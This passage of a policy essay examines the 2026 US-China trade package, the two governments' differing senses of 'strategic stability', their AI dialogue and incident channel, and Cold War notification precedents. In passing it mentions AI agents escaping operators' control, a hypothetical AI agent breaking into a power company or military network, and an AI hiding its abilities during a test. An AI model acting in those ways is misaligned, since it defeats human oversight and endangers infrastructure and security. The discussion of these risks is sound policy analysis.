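| New trade and investment boards | The "cornerstone" of the agreement | Preliminary results, with details still under negotiation |
| Purchases | At least $17 billion of farm goods a year until 2028, and 200 Boeing aircraft to begin with | No dates or amounts for many of the arrangements |
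| Rare earths | A supply problem for China to address | Not named in the main account |
| Iran | Must not have a nuclear weapon; the Strait of Hormuz should reopen | Dialogue, a ceasefire and peace talks |

The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said stability was based on the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which Washington acknowledged Beijing's position on Taiwan and said it intended to reduce arms sales to the island. Chinese strategists had used the term in this broad political sense for years. Liu concludes that Washington wants "economic calm" and Beijing wants "political caution."

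The American account is more surprising, because American officials had long tried to reserve "strategic stability" for nuclear matters and the White House now used it to describe a trade package. None of the items Liu takes from either account concerns American or Chinese nuclear forces. Washington had adopted Beijing's phrase without its political content, and had also dropped its own nuclear meaning.

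The two governments continued to describe the relationship slightly differently afterwards. Chinese officials say it rests on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House called it "fair and reciprocal" in September, and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". In Chinese usage, "respect" means accepting Communist Party rule and China's claim to Taiwan, so the American side probably left the word out deliberately.

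### One dialogue with two names

The two countries discussed AI within their trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices shortly before Xi's state visit in September 2026. The Americans proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue in the trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)) and named He and Bessent as its leaders (Wallstreetcn, 2026). According to Sing Tao Daily (2026), Bessent wanted the channel to help the two countries agree on the main AI risks, such as AI agents that escape their operators' control.

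Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged him that day to accept safeguards (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)), so Trump had at least simplified China's position.

The governments then announced the same agreement in different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would create a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

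"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the name, but the Chinese text contains no such statement. The name may cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for the future AI that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction expect rivals to sabotage. An American official who promises leadership in "super intelligence" may mean only better chatbots and more data centres, but a Chinese analyst who knows the research could take it as a bid for permanent dominance.

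Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That leaves economic officials in charge of the AI dialogue and military officers in charge of military crises. An AI-assisted attack on a bank would be a matter for the economic officials, and a drone that strayed into a warship's path would be one for the officers, but an AI agent that broke into a military network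 might not clearly belong to either group.

Three days after the visit, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry described the AI dialogue as part of building the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's Japanese service, 2026). On that view, AI talks depend on how the two countries are getting on overall, as nuclear talks did in 2024.

### November

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting later that month would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should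 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said much less about winning than he had in May and June.

Six days later, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Within a week, it had offered to share ways of testing powerful models and tried to stop China from building them. The two policies are compatible if Washington wants to be both ahead and safe, but a Chinese official could easily see the talks as a way to manage China's resentment at being kept behind.

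Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is less clear what they agreed:

- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability. Xinhua does not list AI among the plan's subjects, or any other subject.
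- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined the minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). He also said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology.
- Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

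Bessent's version would cover every military decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's version is an American official's summary of a conversation, and Xinhua reports only Xi's general appeal for human control. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to switching on a system that then selects its own targets.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November round. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, so he may have met his Chinese counterparts there, but Xinhua's account of the summit describes no separate session on AI. The known results are the leaders' remarks, which include no list of reportable incidents and no common testing method. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought both sides might prefer to start with farm trade, where they could show results more easily than on AI or chips (Ng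 (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Confidence-building before shared concepts

Lonergan argues for judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are meant to make each government easier for the other to understand, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to turn into a conflict. They do not slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead, and nobody will verify or enforce them.

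This seems right, and it explains how Trump could accept the channel while ruling out limits. Human control of nuclear weapons is the one case that is hard to classify. A promise not to hand a decision to a machine restricts what a government may do, so it is more than an exchange of information, but without verification it isn't quite arms control.

The closest Cold War precedent is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971, eight months before the ABM Treaty. Each promised to notify the other at once if a risk of war could arise from an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or from an unidentified object detected by its warning systems. They agreed on when to notify each other while they still disagreed about what stability meant. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute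 for Security and Technology, an American research group, similarly think that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

A habit of reporting accidents accurately could make each government's reports more believable to the other, even if neither has a theory of stability. In an example with invented figures, an AI agent running on American computers breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. Washington reports that it was an accident. If Beijing believes that Washington reports every real accident but would also call half of its deliberate attacks accidents, its estimate falls only to about 18 percent. If years of accurate reports have persuaded Beijing that Washington would lie about only one in ten deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to about 4 percent.

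But the channel can also cause alarm. Suppose Washington reports only 80 percent of its accidents, because companies run most of the advanced systems and are sometimes slow to notice what went wrong. Beijing still thinks that Washington would disguise half of its attacks. If no message comes, Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident was an attack rises from 30 percent to about 52. The two governments would therefore need to agree on what to report and how soon, which requires some shared idea of which incidents are dangerous. The 1971 agreement was easier to write because everyone could recognise a nuclear explosion. An AI that hides its abilities during a test might alarm American researchers but seem like a technical fault to Chinese officials, while a chatbot that spread rumours about the Communist Party might produce the opposite reactions.

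China's record with other channels is also discouraging. It cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing treats the AI channel the same way, it may stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.
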